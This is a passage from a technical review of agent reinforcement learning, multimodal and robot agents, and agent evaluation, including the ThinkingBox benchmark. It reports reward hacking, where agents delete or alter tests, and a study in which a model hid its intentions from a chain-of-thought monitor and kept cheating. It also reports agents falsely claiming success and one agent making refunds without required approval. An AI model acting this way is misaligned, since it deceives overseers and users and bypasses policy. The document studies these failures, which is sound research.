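Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a failure that is harder to notice, which they call template collapse. The model's thoughts still vary from one attempt to the next, but they no longer depend on the task. The researchers detect this by calculating how probable each thought would be after every prompt in a batch. If a thought fits the other prompts as well as its own, it is a template. The underlying equation splits the total variety of the thoughts into two parts:

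$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

*I*(*X*;*Z*) measures how much the thoughts *Z* depend on the prompt *X*, and *H*(*Z*|*X*) measures how much the thoughts vary when the prompt stays the same. Developers usually monitor only *H*(*Z*|*X*), which can stay high while *I*(*X*;*Z*) falls to zero. Across training runs, the best measure of dependence on the prompt had a correlation of 0.39 with success, while measures of variety had slightly negative correlations with it.

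Uniform rewards are again part of the explanation. Besides rewarding success, training usually includes terms that keep the model close to its earlier behaviour and keep its output varied. These terms have the same strength on every task. If all the attempts at a task score about the same, the advantages are close to zero, and these terms cause most of the change to the model.

Training on the tasks whose rewards varied most raised PPO's best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake. It had little effect in some other combinations of game, model and algorithm, and slightly lowered a few scores. It stopped helping on Frozen Lake when at least 80% of the movement was random, because the rewards then varied mostly through luck.

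### Slow tools and simulated worlds

Acting also makes training slower. A reasoning model produces tokens continuously until it answers, so the processors running it stay busy. A coding agent has to wait whenever it runs its tests. *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*, a technical explainer, estimates this wait at 5 to 30 seconds. If the model writes for 10 seconds and the tests then take 20, a processor that handles only this attempt is idle two-thirds of the time. GRPO can add to the delay because it can't compare a group of attempts until the slowest one finishes.

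Developers can reduce the waste by running many attempts at once and by separating the machines that generate attempts from those that update the model. In *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, Lin argues that training becomes extremely slow without this separation. But with it, some attempts come from an older version of the model. In the RAGEN experiments, agents learned faster and generalized better when each update used fresh attempts.

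GRPO also needs several attempts from the same starting point. An agent can't buy the same real ticket four times, so developers need copies or simulations that they can reset. A maths problem requires a question and a correct answer, while the flight task requires a program that responds plausibly to anything the agent might click and then checks whether the traveller has the right ticket.

Lin says that when models learned from examples, developers paid most attention to the diversity of the data. He thinks they should now pay as much attention to whether their environments are realistic, varied, stable and hard to exploit. *RAGEN* provides some support for variety. With the same total number of attempts, agents that tried many Sokoban puzzles four times each later solved 25.4% of puzzles with unfamiliar symbols, compared with 20.2% for agents that tried fewer puzzles 32 times each.

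A model can also fail to learn something because its training environment never requires it. In training, the game of Snake paused until the model moved, so the model had no need to act quickly.

### Shortcuts that earn full marks

An agent can learn to cheat if its training environment has a flaw. Lin warns that a model with a search engine may look up the answers to its training tasks, and that a coding agent may find information in a project's records that dates from after its task. *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking* also describes an agent that changes a test so its faulty program passes.

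GRPO can't distinguish such an attempt from an honest success. Suppose four attempts to repair a program receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, but the two rewarded attempts deleted the failing test while the other two made real progress on the repair. The advantages are again +1, −1, −1 and +1, so training makes deleting the test more likely and the honest work less likely.

A reasoning model can also earn a reward it doesn't deserve, for instance by guessing the right number after faulty reasoning. But it can't alter the program that checks its answer. An agent sometimes can, if that program or its data are in the environment where the agent works. The agent's scores may then rise because it has gotten better at cheating, and developers may think it has become more capable.

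Monitoring the model's thoughts catches some cheating. *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking* describes a 2025 study of OpenAI's o3-mini by Baker and colleagues, in which a weaker model detected cheating by reading the chain of thought. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the agent learned to write thoughts that hid its intentions, and it kept cheating. Fixing the environment is safer. Developers can keep tests and answers where the agent can't reach them, and they can check the finished program or booking directly, since an agent may falsely report success.

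### Does training shape a model or a whole system?

GRPO changes only the model's parameters, so Lin's claim that developers now train the agent together with its harness and environment is wrong if taken literally. A more useful reading is that a model becomes a good agent only by training in an environment, so the environment determines much of what it learns.

Refusals learned in chat-based safety training often didn't carry over to tool calls, which fits this view. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to their chat-based training made Claude's conduct as an agent improve faster, even though the tools weren't useful for the tasks. The training setting can therefore affect how a model behaves as an agent, even when the model doesn't act as one during training.

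*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial counterexample. Zhen and colleagues first trained models to imitate expert recordings, then applied reinforcement learning to a fixed collection of recorded attempts, using critics to judge individual steps. Mistral-7B trained this way completed 97.0% of unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 76.9% for the best earlier method they tested on the same model. Evidently, an environment doesn't have to be running while the model learns. But the recordings came from ALFWorld, and some were the partly trained model's own attempts. Zhen and colleagues also replaced the full history that the model reads at each step with a short summary of its progress, so some of the improvement may have come from this change to the harness.

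The advice chats in *Teaching Claude Why* are a stronger counterexample, because they involved no environment and still changed how Claude used tools. However, Claude could already operate those tools, so the chats only had to change what it was willing to do with them. Schneider and colleagues' Snake model and Zhen and colleagues' household agents had to learn to handle unfamiliar environments, and they learned from the environment's responses, live or recorded. Advice about good conduct would not have taught them when to turn the snake or where to look for a missing cup.

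## Images as a space for thought and as a view of the world

A household robot looks for a missing cup in pictures from its camera, and an agent on an airline's site often works from screenshots. Both need a multimodal model, which handles images, video or sound as well as text. The model can use a picture as scratch paper, for example by enlarging a corner or drawing a line across it. It can also use the picture to see what is currently in front of it, in which case the picture's age matters.

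### Thinking with images

Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, a survey of the field, distinguish thinking with an image from merely thinking about it. A model that thinks about an image converts it once into numbers, called features, and does all its reasoning in text. Each token *x* then depends on the text so far, the features *v* and the question *Q*:

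$$x_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1},\, v,\, Q)$$

The sign ~ means the model draws the token from these probabilities. The features never change, so the model can't later retrieve a detail they don't capture.

A model that thinks with images can add new pictures to its reasoning. Each step *z* is either a text or an image, and it depends on all the steps before it as well as on the original image *I*:

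$$z_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1},\, I,\, Q), \qquad z_t \in \mathcal{T} \cup \mathcal{V}$$

Here 𝒯 contains every possible text and 𝒱 every possible image. In a geometry problem, for example, the model can draw an extra line on the diagram and use the new diagram as input. The line may reveal a right angle that would otherwise take a long algebraic argument to find.

Su and colleagues describe three stages in the development of this ability, using the example of fitting a larger sofa into a crowded room:

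- With visual tools, the model picks from a fixed set of programs. It might run one that detects furniture and another that estimates distances. If the gap is 1.5 metres and the sofa needs 2, the sofa won't fit.
- With generated code, the model writes a program of its own, such as one that draws a floor plan and tries out different arrangements.
- With imagined images, the model generates a picture of the rearranged room, looks at it and perhaps notices that the sofa now blocks a path.

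They rank the stages by the model's autonomy but point out that imagining isn't always the best method. Measuring the doorway is an easier and more reliable way to find out whether the sofa fits through it than picturing the move.

They are more hopeful about using imagined images to check plans. In their example, a robot has to grasp an apple without knocking over a glass, and the model generates a picture of the attempt. They argue that an impossible plan would produce a visibly nonsensical picture. But a model can also draw a gripper passing beside a glass that the real gripper would hit. The picture may help the model notice an overlooked problem, but if it shows none, that is only weak evidence that the plan will work.

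A misleading image can do more damage than a wrong sentence. Su and colleagues describe a model that tries to zoom in on a product to identify its material, but enlarges the wooden table underneath it instead. The model may then write a sensible analysis of wood grain and varnish. Checking this reasoning for contradictions wouldn't expose the mistake, because every later step is consistent with the enlarged image.

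### Zooming into a photo and scrolling a live page

Su and colleagues contrast thinking with images with agent frameworks, the systems that let a model act.

| | Thinking with images | Agent framework |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Deliberation: to understand a problem better | Execution: to complete a task in an environment |
| Role of an image | A workspace the model can alter | Perception, a snapshot of the world outside |
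| Intermediate steps | Internal artifacts, such as a marked-up diagram | Instructions, such as a command to a program or a motor |

They treat thinking with images and agents as complementary. They compare thinking with images to an engine and the agent to the machine around it, which has sensors, memory and ways to act.

The contrast helps distinguish zooming into a photo from scrolling a live page, which otherwise look much alike. A model with a photo of an airport's departure board can enlarge the rows in any order, and repeating a crop gives the same image. On an airline's live page, scrolling down may load more flights, and prices may change while the agent reads. Scrolling doesn't change the airline's records, but it moves the buttons on the screen, so clicking a position the agent noted earlier will have a different effect.

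The contrast between artifacts and instructions is less clear. In the survey's own formal description of visual tools, the model writes a command and a separate program carries it out. A crop, already a hard case for definitions of acting, is therefore an instruction that produces an artifact. An agent can also take a screenshot of the live page and enlarge the fare to read it, which makes the screenshot both a view of the site and a workspace.

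The contrast therefore applies better to each use of an image than to whole systems. The two kinds of use differ in whether the conclusion depends on the image still being current. If a model correctly reads in a screenshot that the 17:40 flight costs $300, that will always be true of the screenshot, but the flight's price may have changed by the time the agent pays.

### One click, step by step

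A screen agent sees screenshots and works with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would. Many earlier agents instead read a page's HTML, the code that a browser turns into a page. Su and colleagues report that CogAgent, which works directly from pixels, can outperform agents that use extracted HTML. An agent that works from pixels can also use programs whose code it can't read. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes demonstrations in which GPT-6 Astra formats legal documents in a word processor and navigates the website of the Texas motor vehicle department.

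To rebook the Newark flight, such an agent has to press a button marked "Change flight". The table traces this one click, using invented measurements.

| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The harness captures a screen 2,560 pixels wide and 1,440 high, and halves its size for the model | A pop-up covers the button, or the smaller image makes 17:10 look like 17:40 |
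| Locating the button | The model finds "Change flight" in the image | There are two such buttons, one for each passenger, or an advertisement looks like one |
| Coordinates | The model writes a click at (900, 410) | The position is slightly off |
| Click | The harness doubles both numbers and clicks at (1800, 820) | The harness doesn't rescale the numbers, or the page has moved since the screenshot |
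| New screenshot | The harness captures the screen again | It does so before the new page has loaded |
| Checking the effect | The model looks for a list of Thursday's flights | The page looks right, but the site has opened the wrong booking |

Visual grounding means connecting a description, such as "the button for changing flights", to a place in an image. It demands more precision than answering questions about the image. A model that places the button "at the upper right" has understood the page, but the harness needs x and y coordinates to click it. Suppose the button is 30 pixels high on the real screen, and the model, working from a half-size image, aims 8 pixels below its centre. The click lands 16 pixels below the centre on the real screen, one pixel outside the button. In a tightly packed list, the same error could select the next flight.

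An agent that takes a screenshot too soon after a successful click may see the old page, conclude that the click did nothing and click again. This does no harm if the button only opens a page, but if the button buys a ticket, the second click may buy another one unless the site blocks duplicate purchases. The agent should wait and look again before repeating a click that costs money.

When a model only has to name a flight from screenshots, its answer can be outdated if the screenshots are old. But the screenshots don't change while the model thinks, so a row it found earlier is still in the same place.

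A click is different because it takes effect on the current screen, which may have changed since the screenshot was taken. If a banner finishes loading and pushes the page down by 60 pixels, a click that was correct for the screenshot lands in the wrong place. The agent's own clicks can also make its screenshots outdated by replacing the page it has just examined. Long thoughts give the screen more time to change, as when GPT-6 Astra clicked on a League of Legends fight that was already over.

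A harness can catch many of these errors by taking another screenshot just before an important click and comparing the area around the target with the same area in the model's earlier screenshot. If the two differ, it cancels the click and sends the model the new screenshot. The page could still change in the last few milliseconds, but that is much less likely than a change during ten seconds of reasoning.

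### Remembering what is no longer in view

The payment page probably won't show the fare rules the agent read three pages earlier. The harness could keep every screenshot in the prompt, but Su and colleagues note that a model divides a single image into thousands of patches, each of which takes computation. If each screenshot used 1,500 tokens, a modest figure chosen for illustration, 200 screenshots would take up 300,000 tokens. A harness can instead keep the latest few and have the model write notes on the others. A note such as "flight B, $300 at 14:05" should include the time so that the model can tell how old the price is.

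A robot test called RoboColiseum shows what can happen without such a record. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), describes experiments in which researchers removed parts of the system around a model that controlled a simulated robot. The system put a block into a box in all four layouts they tried when it had its history, but in only two when it didn't. In the other two, the robot picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it.

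Four layouts are too few to measure the size of the effect, but POMDP theory predicts this behaviour in an agent that responds only to its current view.

### Training an agent to describe and predict

Even with a good memory, an agent has to work out things that no image shows directly, such as whether the site has saved its choice of flight. *VAGEN* (2025) trains vision agents to reason in writing at every turn, describing the present situation (state estimation) and predicting the result of their next action (transition modelling). On the airline's site, the agent might write that it has selected the 17:40 flight on Thursday, and that clicking "Continue" will open a page with a total of $300.

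The training rewards the agent for completing the task and also for how closely its descriptions and predictions match the truth, so it can learn from every turn. Suppose an attempt fails on the tenth and last turn because the agent clicks on Wednesday, believing that it is clicking on Thursday. A single score for the whole attempt penalizes all ten turns equally. If each accurate description and each accurate prediction also earns 0.1 (again an invented value), and only the last prediction was wrong, the first nine turns earn 0.2 each and the last earns 0.1. The lower reward shows which turn the agent misjudged the page on.

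*VAGEN* also changes how training assigns credit. Its method, Bi-Level GAE, first estimates how much a whole turn contributed and then distributes that credit among the turn's tokens. The paper reports significant improvements in task performance and visual reasoning quality, though it covers a limited range of models and environments.

Rewarding an agent for accurate descriptions requires knowing the true state. A simulator has it in memory, but nobody outside an airline can look up the true state of its website, so this training suits simulated sites better than live ones. Rewarding predictions can also discourage action, because an agent that does nothing can predict the next screen almost perfectly. The reward for finishing the task therefore has to be large enough to make acting worthwhile.

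After training, predictions can help the agent catch its own errors, as they helped GPT-6 Astra in the maze game. If it predicted a page of Thursday's flights and gets a login page, the mismatch immediately shows that something went wrong.

### Choosing where to look

Many multimodal agents look more closely at an image when they don't need to. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that existing open-source agents often called a tool on more than 80 or 90% of questions. The tools could search the web or run code that crops and enlarges an image. Some calls were pointless, such as rotating a picture that was already clear. Unnecessary calls waste time, and their results can distract a model that was about to answer correctly.

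One obvious remedy is to subtract a small penalty for each call from the reward for a right answer. Yan and colleagues argue that this rarely works well. If the penalty is large, the model avoids tools even on questions that need them. If it is small, differences in accuracy swamp it when GRPO compares the attempts. Their method, HDPO, therefore calculates two separate advantages. One compares the accuracy of all the attempts. The other compares only the attempts with right answers, using the reward

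$$R^{\text{tool}}_i = \frac{1}{T_i + 1}$$

where *Tᵢ* here is the number of tool calls in attempt *i*. A wrong answer gets no credit for being quick. The accuracy advantage has a weight of 1 in training and the tool advantage a weight of 0.15.

For example, suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and three are right.

| Attempt | Accuracy advantage | Tool advantage | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
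| Right, no tool calls | +0.58 | +1.34 | +0.78 |
| Right, one call | +0.58 | −0.27 | +0.54 |
| Right, three calls | +0.58 | −1.07 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, no calls | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

All the right answers become more likely, but those with fewer calls gain more. On a hard question where only attempts with a crop succeed, the model still learns to crop.

Yan and colleagues used this method to train Metis from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They also cleaned up the examples it learned from beforehand by removing questions that the original model could always answer without tools, as well as records in which the code didn't run but the tool's supposed result was still correct. Such records teach a model to ignore what its tools return.

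In the main comparison, the model trained with ordinary GRPO called tools in 98% of cases, and the one trained with HDPO did so in 2%. Accuracy was also higher with HDPO, as the table shows for tests of fine visual detail (V* Bench), very large images (HRBench-8K) and reasoning about scientific charts (CharXiv).

| Training | V* Bench | HRBench-8K | CharXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.4% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
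| GRPO, accuracy only | 88.7% | 79.2% | 51.0% |
| HDPO, tool weight 0.10 | 88.0% | 81.0% | 52.7% |
| HDPO, tool weight 0.15 | 91.1% | 82.0% | 54.1% |
| HDPO, tool weight 0.20 | 87.4% | 80.5% | 51.5% |

The fall in tool use is far too large to be chance. The gains in accuracy are less certain, because two of the three HDPO versions did worse than ordinary GRPO on V* Bench. The results show that a model can drop nearly all its tool calls without becoming less accurate, so most of those calls contributed little.

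This doesn't mean that agents should look less in general. These tests use fixed images, where a needless crop wastes time and a missing one leads to a wrong answer. On a live site, some looks guard against rare but expensive errors. Suppose checking the date again before payment prevents one mistake in a hundred bookings. An agent trained with HDPO that skips the check would earn a bonus for using fewer calls on 99 of those bookings and fail on one. Developers would have to exempt such checks from the call count or penalize the failure much more than an ordinary wrong answer.

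### Slow planners and fast controllers

A robot has to keep looking while it moves. Suppose a model takes two seconds to examine a picture and choose a movement, and the robot's hand moves at 20 centimetres a second. By the time the model responds, the hand is 40 centimetres from where it was in the picture. A small controller that runs 50 times a second can send 100 corrections in that time. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, say that robots must "think fast" and time their decisions to the physical world.

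Many robots combine a slow planner, which decides what to do next, with a fast controller, which moves the joints. The controller is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Google DeepMind (2026) offers a reasoning model, ER 2, for planning and VLAs for control. One of the VLAs runs on the robot itself and can adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data.

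*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new VLA from Google DeepMind in November 2026. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a report from the Chinese news site ifeng, describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the required order. A Gemini Robotics ER model tracked the whole job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Together, the two models succeeded 96% of the time.

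Google also tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30 to 100% over the previous baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robot worked 20 to 30% faster. But Google didn't publish the number of factory trials or how long each took. A robot that succeeds 96% of the time fails on one part in 25, and whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly it detects the failure and recovers.

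The planner needs feedback on what the controller did. If the hand drops a bracket on the way, the planner's next instruction will be wrong unless a camera or sensor reports the loss. In one RoboColiseum experiment, researchers stopped giving the model feedback on how far each movement had deviated from its instructions. Success fell from 90% to 80%, the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time rose from 32.5 minutes to 58.3. The model had to find and correct errors that the feedback would have revealed immediately.

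A slow model can manage without a fast controller if its environment doesn't change while it thinks. Williams describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. After five iterations, the painting was very good. Paint, unlike a falling cup, stays in place while the model compares the canvas with the original.

### A language model in charge of a humanoid

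General-purpose language models can now do a surprising amount with a whole robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them in November on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked in harnesses made for coding agents. For each of ten tasks, a model practised once in each of five scenes and could keep only its notes and the code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

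| Model | Successes in 100 episodes | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

The results varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every episode. Astra also played every melody correctly on a toy piano, got every sum right on an abacus and fitted every part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. In 90 episodes of loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

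Planning can't explain these failures, since another task required finding checkmate, which is far harder than working out that laundry goes into the drum. The models seem to lack a more physical skill. Clothes change shape when a hand grips them, and a dish has to fit between the prongs of a rack, so the robot has to adjust its grip as it goes. The piano and the abacus have rigid parts in fixed places, so a model can write code for the movements they require and reuse it after practice.

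RoboColiseum also found that a model can recognise an object without knowing how to handle it. One model correctly identified a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the researchers added an instruction to hold the pot by its handles, the model lifted it with both hands. The arms were capable of the movement, and the model needed only to be told a fact about pots that it could presumably have stated if asked.

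The humanoid test and the factory trial don't show that either approach is better. The factory robot used a model built to control robots and repeated one kind of job. The humanoid attempted ten very different jobs in simulation after five practice runs at each.

### One model or several?

The main argument for a single end-to-end model, which goes directly from images to actions, is that information gets lost between separate parts. Yao and colleagues, in their survey of agentic multimodal models, write a fixed pipeline as a chain of functions, each of which receives only the output of the one before:

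$$\text{output} = f_T(f_{T-1}(\cdots f_1(x)))$$

*A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (Mokaria, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs. In delegated perception, a tool turns the image into text for a language model. If the text describes a screenshot but leaves out, say, that the "Pay" button is greyed out, the model cannot recover that fact. In late fusion, a separate encoder turns the image into the kind of numbers the language model uses for words. In early fusion, one model learns from images and text together. The survey concludes that agents with either kind of fusion generally outperform those that rely on text descriptions. Early fusion is better for fine detail, while late fusion is lighter and faster.

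An experiment with a real two-armed robot also supports this. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests when it controlled the robot directly from what it saw, while a classical control system succeeded 30% of the time. When Astra had to choose from a menu of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded only 25% of the time, even on the easier test. Since the model was the same, the menu probably limited its performance.

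Speed and cost are reasons to build a robot from separate parts. In Toropov's experiment, Astra needed special adjustments because it responded slowly, and each episode cost about $5. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) also finds that robots are still slow and that the most capable systems cost the most. Developers can also test or replace one part without disturbing the others. In Google's tests of disguised harmful requests to robots, for example, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% and Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%. A developer with a modular robot could switch to a planner that resists more of these requests and keep the controller that moves the hands.

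The evidence is mixed on whether general models are more skilled at robot tasks than specialized ones. In RoboColiseum, four general models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, beat specialized robot models at following instructions and understanding space. But all four lost to a specialized model called Paimon at manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In Playground's index, which combines results from several robot tests, general language models took first and second place in November, ahead of every specialized design. The index includes newer models (GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2) and a different mix of tasks, so both results can be right. Playground has also followed five tests since January 2025. In August 2026, the best system could complete a quarter of their tasks at least four times in five, and by November it could complete 43% that reliably. Any advantage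 specialized models have at manipulation may therefore not last.

Much of the dispute is about what information the parts of a system pass to each other. A planner that can send only the instruction "pick up the cup" leaves out what it saw of the cup's position and the glass next to it. It could send an image instead. Su and colleagues describe CoT-VLA, a model that substantially improves manipulation by first generating an image of the next subgoal and then choosing movements to reach it. Separate parts could exchange such images too.

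Models can also control robots at different levels. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models several ways to operate robots, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. A general model can also write the fast controller, thinking for as long as it needs, and the finished program then reacts without waiting for the model. Toropov suggests combining such code with end-to-end models, so that a robot could use a program for movements that are easy to specify and a learned controller for dishes and laundry.

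## How to evaluate a system that acts

A tester can grade the screenshot version of the flight task with just an answer key, but has to check the results of the agent's actions in the live version.

### Checking the records

For the Newark traveller, a thorough test would look up several things after the agent stops.

| What the records should show | Example of an error this catches |
|---|---|
| A confirmed seat on a flight that arrives by Thursday evening | The payment failed, but the agent reported a booking |
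| The right passenger and destination | The agent changed a companion's ticket |
| A change that the fare rules allow | The agent changed a basic-economy ticket |
| One charge on the card | A repeated click bought a second ticket |
| No change to any other booking | The agent also cancelled the flight home |

A second ticket and a cancelled flight home are side effects, meaning changes the task didn't call for. To find them, a test has to check records the agent had no reason to change. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, grades them by comparing the software's state before and after a run.

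Testers who instead compare the agent's steps with a reference solution would fail many good attempts. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* points out that an agent might read a support ticket before the booking, skip a redundant lookup or retry after a temporary error, and still finish the task correctly.

Checking the final records doesn't catch every kind of misconduct. An agent that opens a stranger's booking and reads out the address may leave the database unchanged, so evaluators also have to check the agent's messages and tool calls.

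### How ThinkingBox works

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system for testing agents on office and customer service work. Its 507 tasks take place at five invented organisations: an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's IT desk and a consultancy's IT and HR desk. The agent has 27 to 38 tools, depending on the organisation, and a written policy that can exceed 3,000 words.

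In one task, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. An attempt goes through these steps:

1. The harness starts a new copy of the hotel's software and loads the initial records, which include a booking with no special requests and an open support ticket.
2. A second language model plays the guest. It gives the booking reference and the exact preference only if the agent asks for them.
3. The agent talks to the guest and calls tools, which change only this copy of the records.
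4. When the conversation ends, the harness collects the final records and compares them with the expected ones. The booking should now contain the request, and the ticket should be marked as solved.
5. The harness shuts the copy down.

Separate copies keep one attempt from affecting the next. If the first agent added the quiet-room request and the record remained, a second agent could pass that check without doing anything.

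An attempt passes only if every check succeeds. If *cᵢ* is 1 when check *i* succeeds and 0 when it fails, the result of an attempt with *m* checks is

$$V = c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_m$$

One failed check therefore makes the whole attempt a failure. For 477 of the tasks, the checks cover only the records and side effects. For the other 30, a language model also judges one or more properties of the final message, such as whether the agent told the guest that a quiet room was not guaranteed. An agent could thus pass most tasks while giving the customer a false account of what it had done.

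The grade also depends on the testers' choice of expected records. In one task, a customer asked for an update on a ticket about a missing parcel. The agent correctly reported that the ticket was open, and the simulated customer replied, "Thanks, that solves it." The attempt failed because the agent had not put the ticket on hold during the carrier's investigation, as company policy required. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent follows policy, but a customer might have called the conversation a success.

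### Failed attempts that look finished

In a ThinkingBox task at the bank, an employee called Daniel, who can already read records in an internal program, asks for permission to edit them. The agent tried to grant the new permission and received an error because Daniel already had access to the program. It should have removed the old permission first. Instead, it told Daniel that it had updated his access.

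Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models to find out how often a failure looks like a success. In 80.9% of them, the agent made at least one state-changing tool call and then ended the conversation normally. In 67.2%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. A tester who relied on these signs would have accepted most of the failures. However, the records showed an unintended extra change after 43.3% of the failed attempts.

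These figures cover attempts that looked complete, whether or not the agent explicitly claimed success. Turing, a company that provides data and tests for AI developers, counted explicit claims in its analysis of Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Agents claimed success in 84.3% of failed attempts and 80.6% of successful ones, so their claims didn't help distinguish the two.

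Agents checked their work about as often in failed attempts (76.8%) as in successful ones (76.4%), so knowing whether an agent had checked did not help distinguish them either. This may be because the most common cause of failure was misreading the problem, and an agent that misreads a problem can repeat the mistake when it checks. For example, an agent that wrongly thinks a traveller wants a Wednesday ticket will confirm that the ticket is for Wednesday and miss the error.

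### Once in twenty tries, or every time

Li and colleagues ran every model on every task 20 times, which allowed them to measure two different things. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* do. If an agent has passed a task *c* times in *n* attempts, the standard estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

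where the lower part of each fraction is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. Suppose an agent passes 10 times out of 20. If we pick two of its attempts at random, there is a 76% chance that at least one passed and a 24% chance that both did.

An average success rate reveals neither quantity. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, and its attempts are independent. It will almost certainly pass every task at least once in 20 tries, but its chance of passing a given task every time is

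$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

so it will pass only about 12 of the tasks 20 times in a row. Another agent might always succeed on 90 of the tasks and never on the other ten. Its average is also 90%, but it passes 90 tasks every time, and giving it more tries doesn't help with the rest.

The second agent is much easier to use because its owner can find out which ten tasks not to give it, while the first agent may fail on any task.

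Both patterns appear in the ThinkingBox results.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 440 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 285 | 70 |

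GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average pass rate. Kimi passed 116 more tasks at least once, but Astra passed more than three times as many tasks in all 20 attempts. If Astra had a 58.3% chance of passing every task, we would expect it to pass almost none of them 20 times in a row. Instead, its successes were concentrated in tasks it could do reliably.

(The paper also reports pass^20 as a percentage, using an estimate that gives partial credit to a task passed 19 times out of 20. This puts GPT-5.4 at 30.6%, although the 128 tasks it passed every time are only 25.2% of the total.)

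Twenty successes in a row don't prove that an agent is dependable. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 times out of 20, yet a company that used it for thousands of requests would see many failures.

The right measure depends on what happens to the failed attempts. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can generate 20 versions of a function, test them all and keep one that works. It is a poor guide to the flight task, because an agent may spend money or cancel tickets in its failed attempts. Unlike an airline, ThinkingBox restores the original records before each attempt.

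Training can make an agent more dependable. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a task in which a traveller wants to exchange a suite for a cheaper room in a $1,450 booking. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, with rewards based on the final records, the model left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts. Across the whole test, the number of tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107.

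ThinkingBox is a limited guide to real work. Each task has only one acceptable final state, so ThinkingBox excludes problems with several good solutions. The simulated customers are cooperative and never change their minds. The tasks also don't represent the mix of requests that any real company receives.

### Four kinds of reliability

A dependable agent should also cope with changes in its surroundings and recognise when it is likely to fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow this broader idea from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, all at Princeton, divide reliability into four parts:

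- Consistency means getting similar results when nothing has changed.
- Robustness means coping with rephrased instructions, tool failures and changes such as a new date format.
- Predictability means having confidence that matches the chance of success.
- Safety means breaking few rules and doing limited harm when things go wrong.

They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the GAIA questions and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. If *p* with the subscript *t* is the share of successful attempts at task *t*, the consistency of results over *T* tasks is

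$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

A task contributes 1 to the consistency score if all five attempts have the same result, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure reliability separately from ability.

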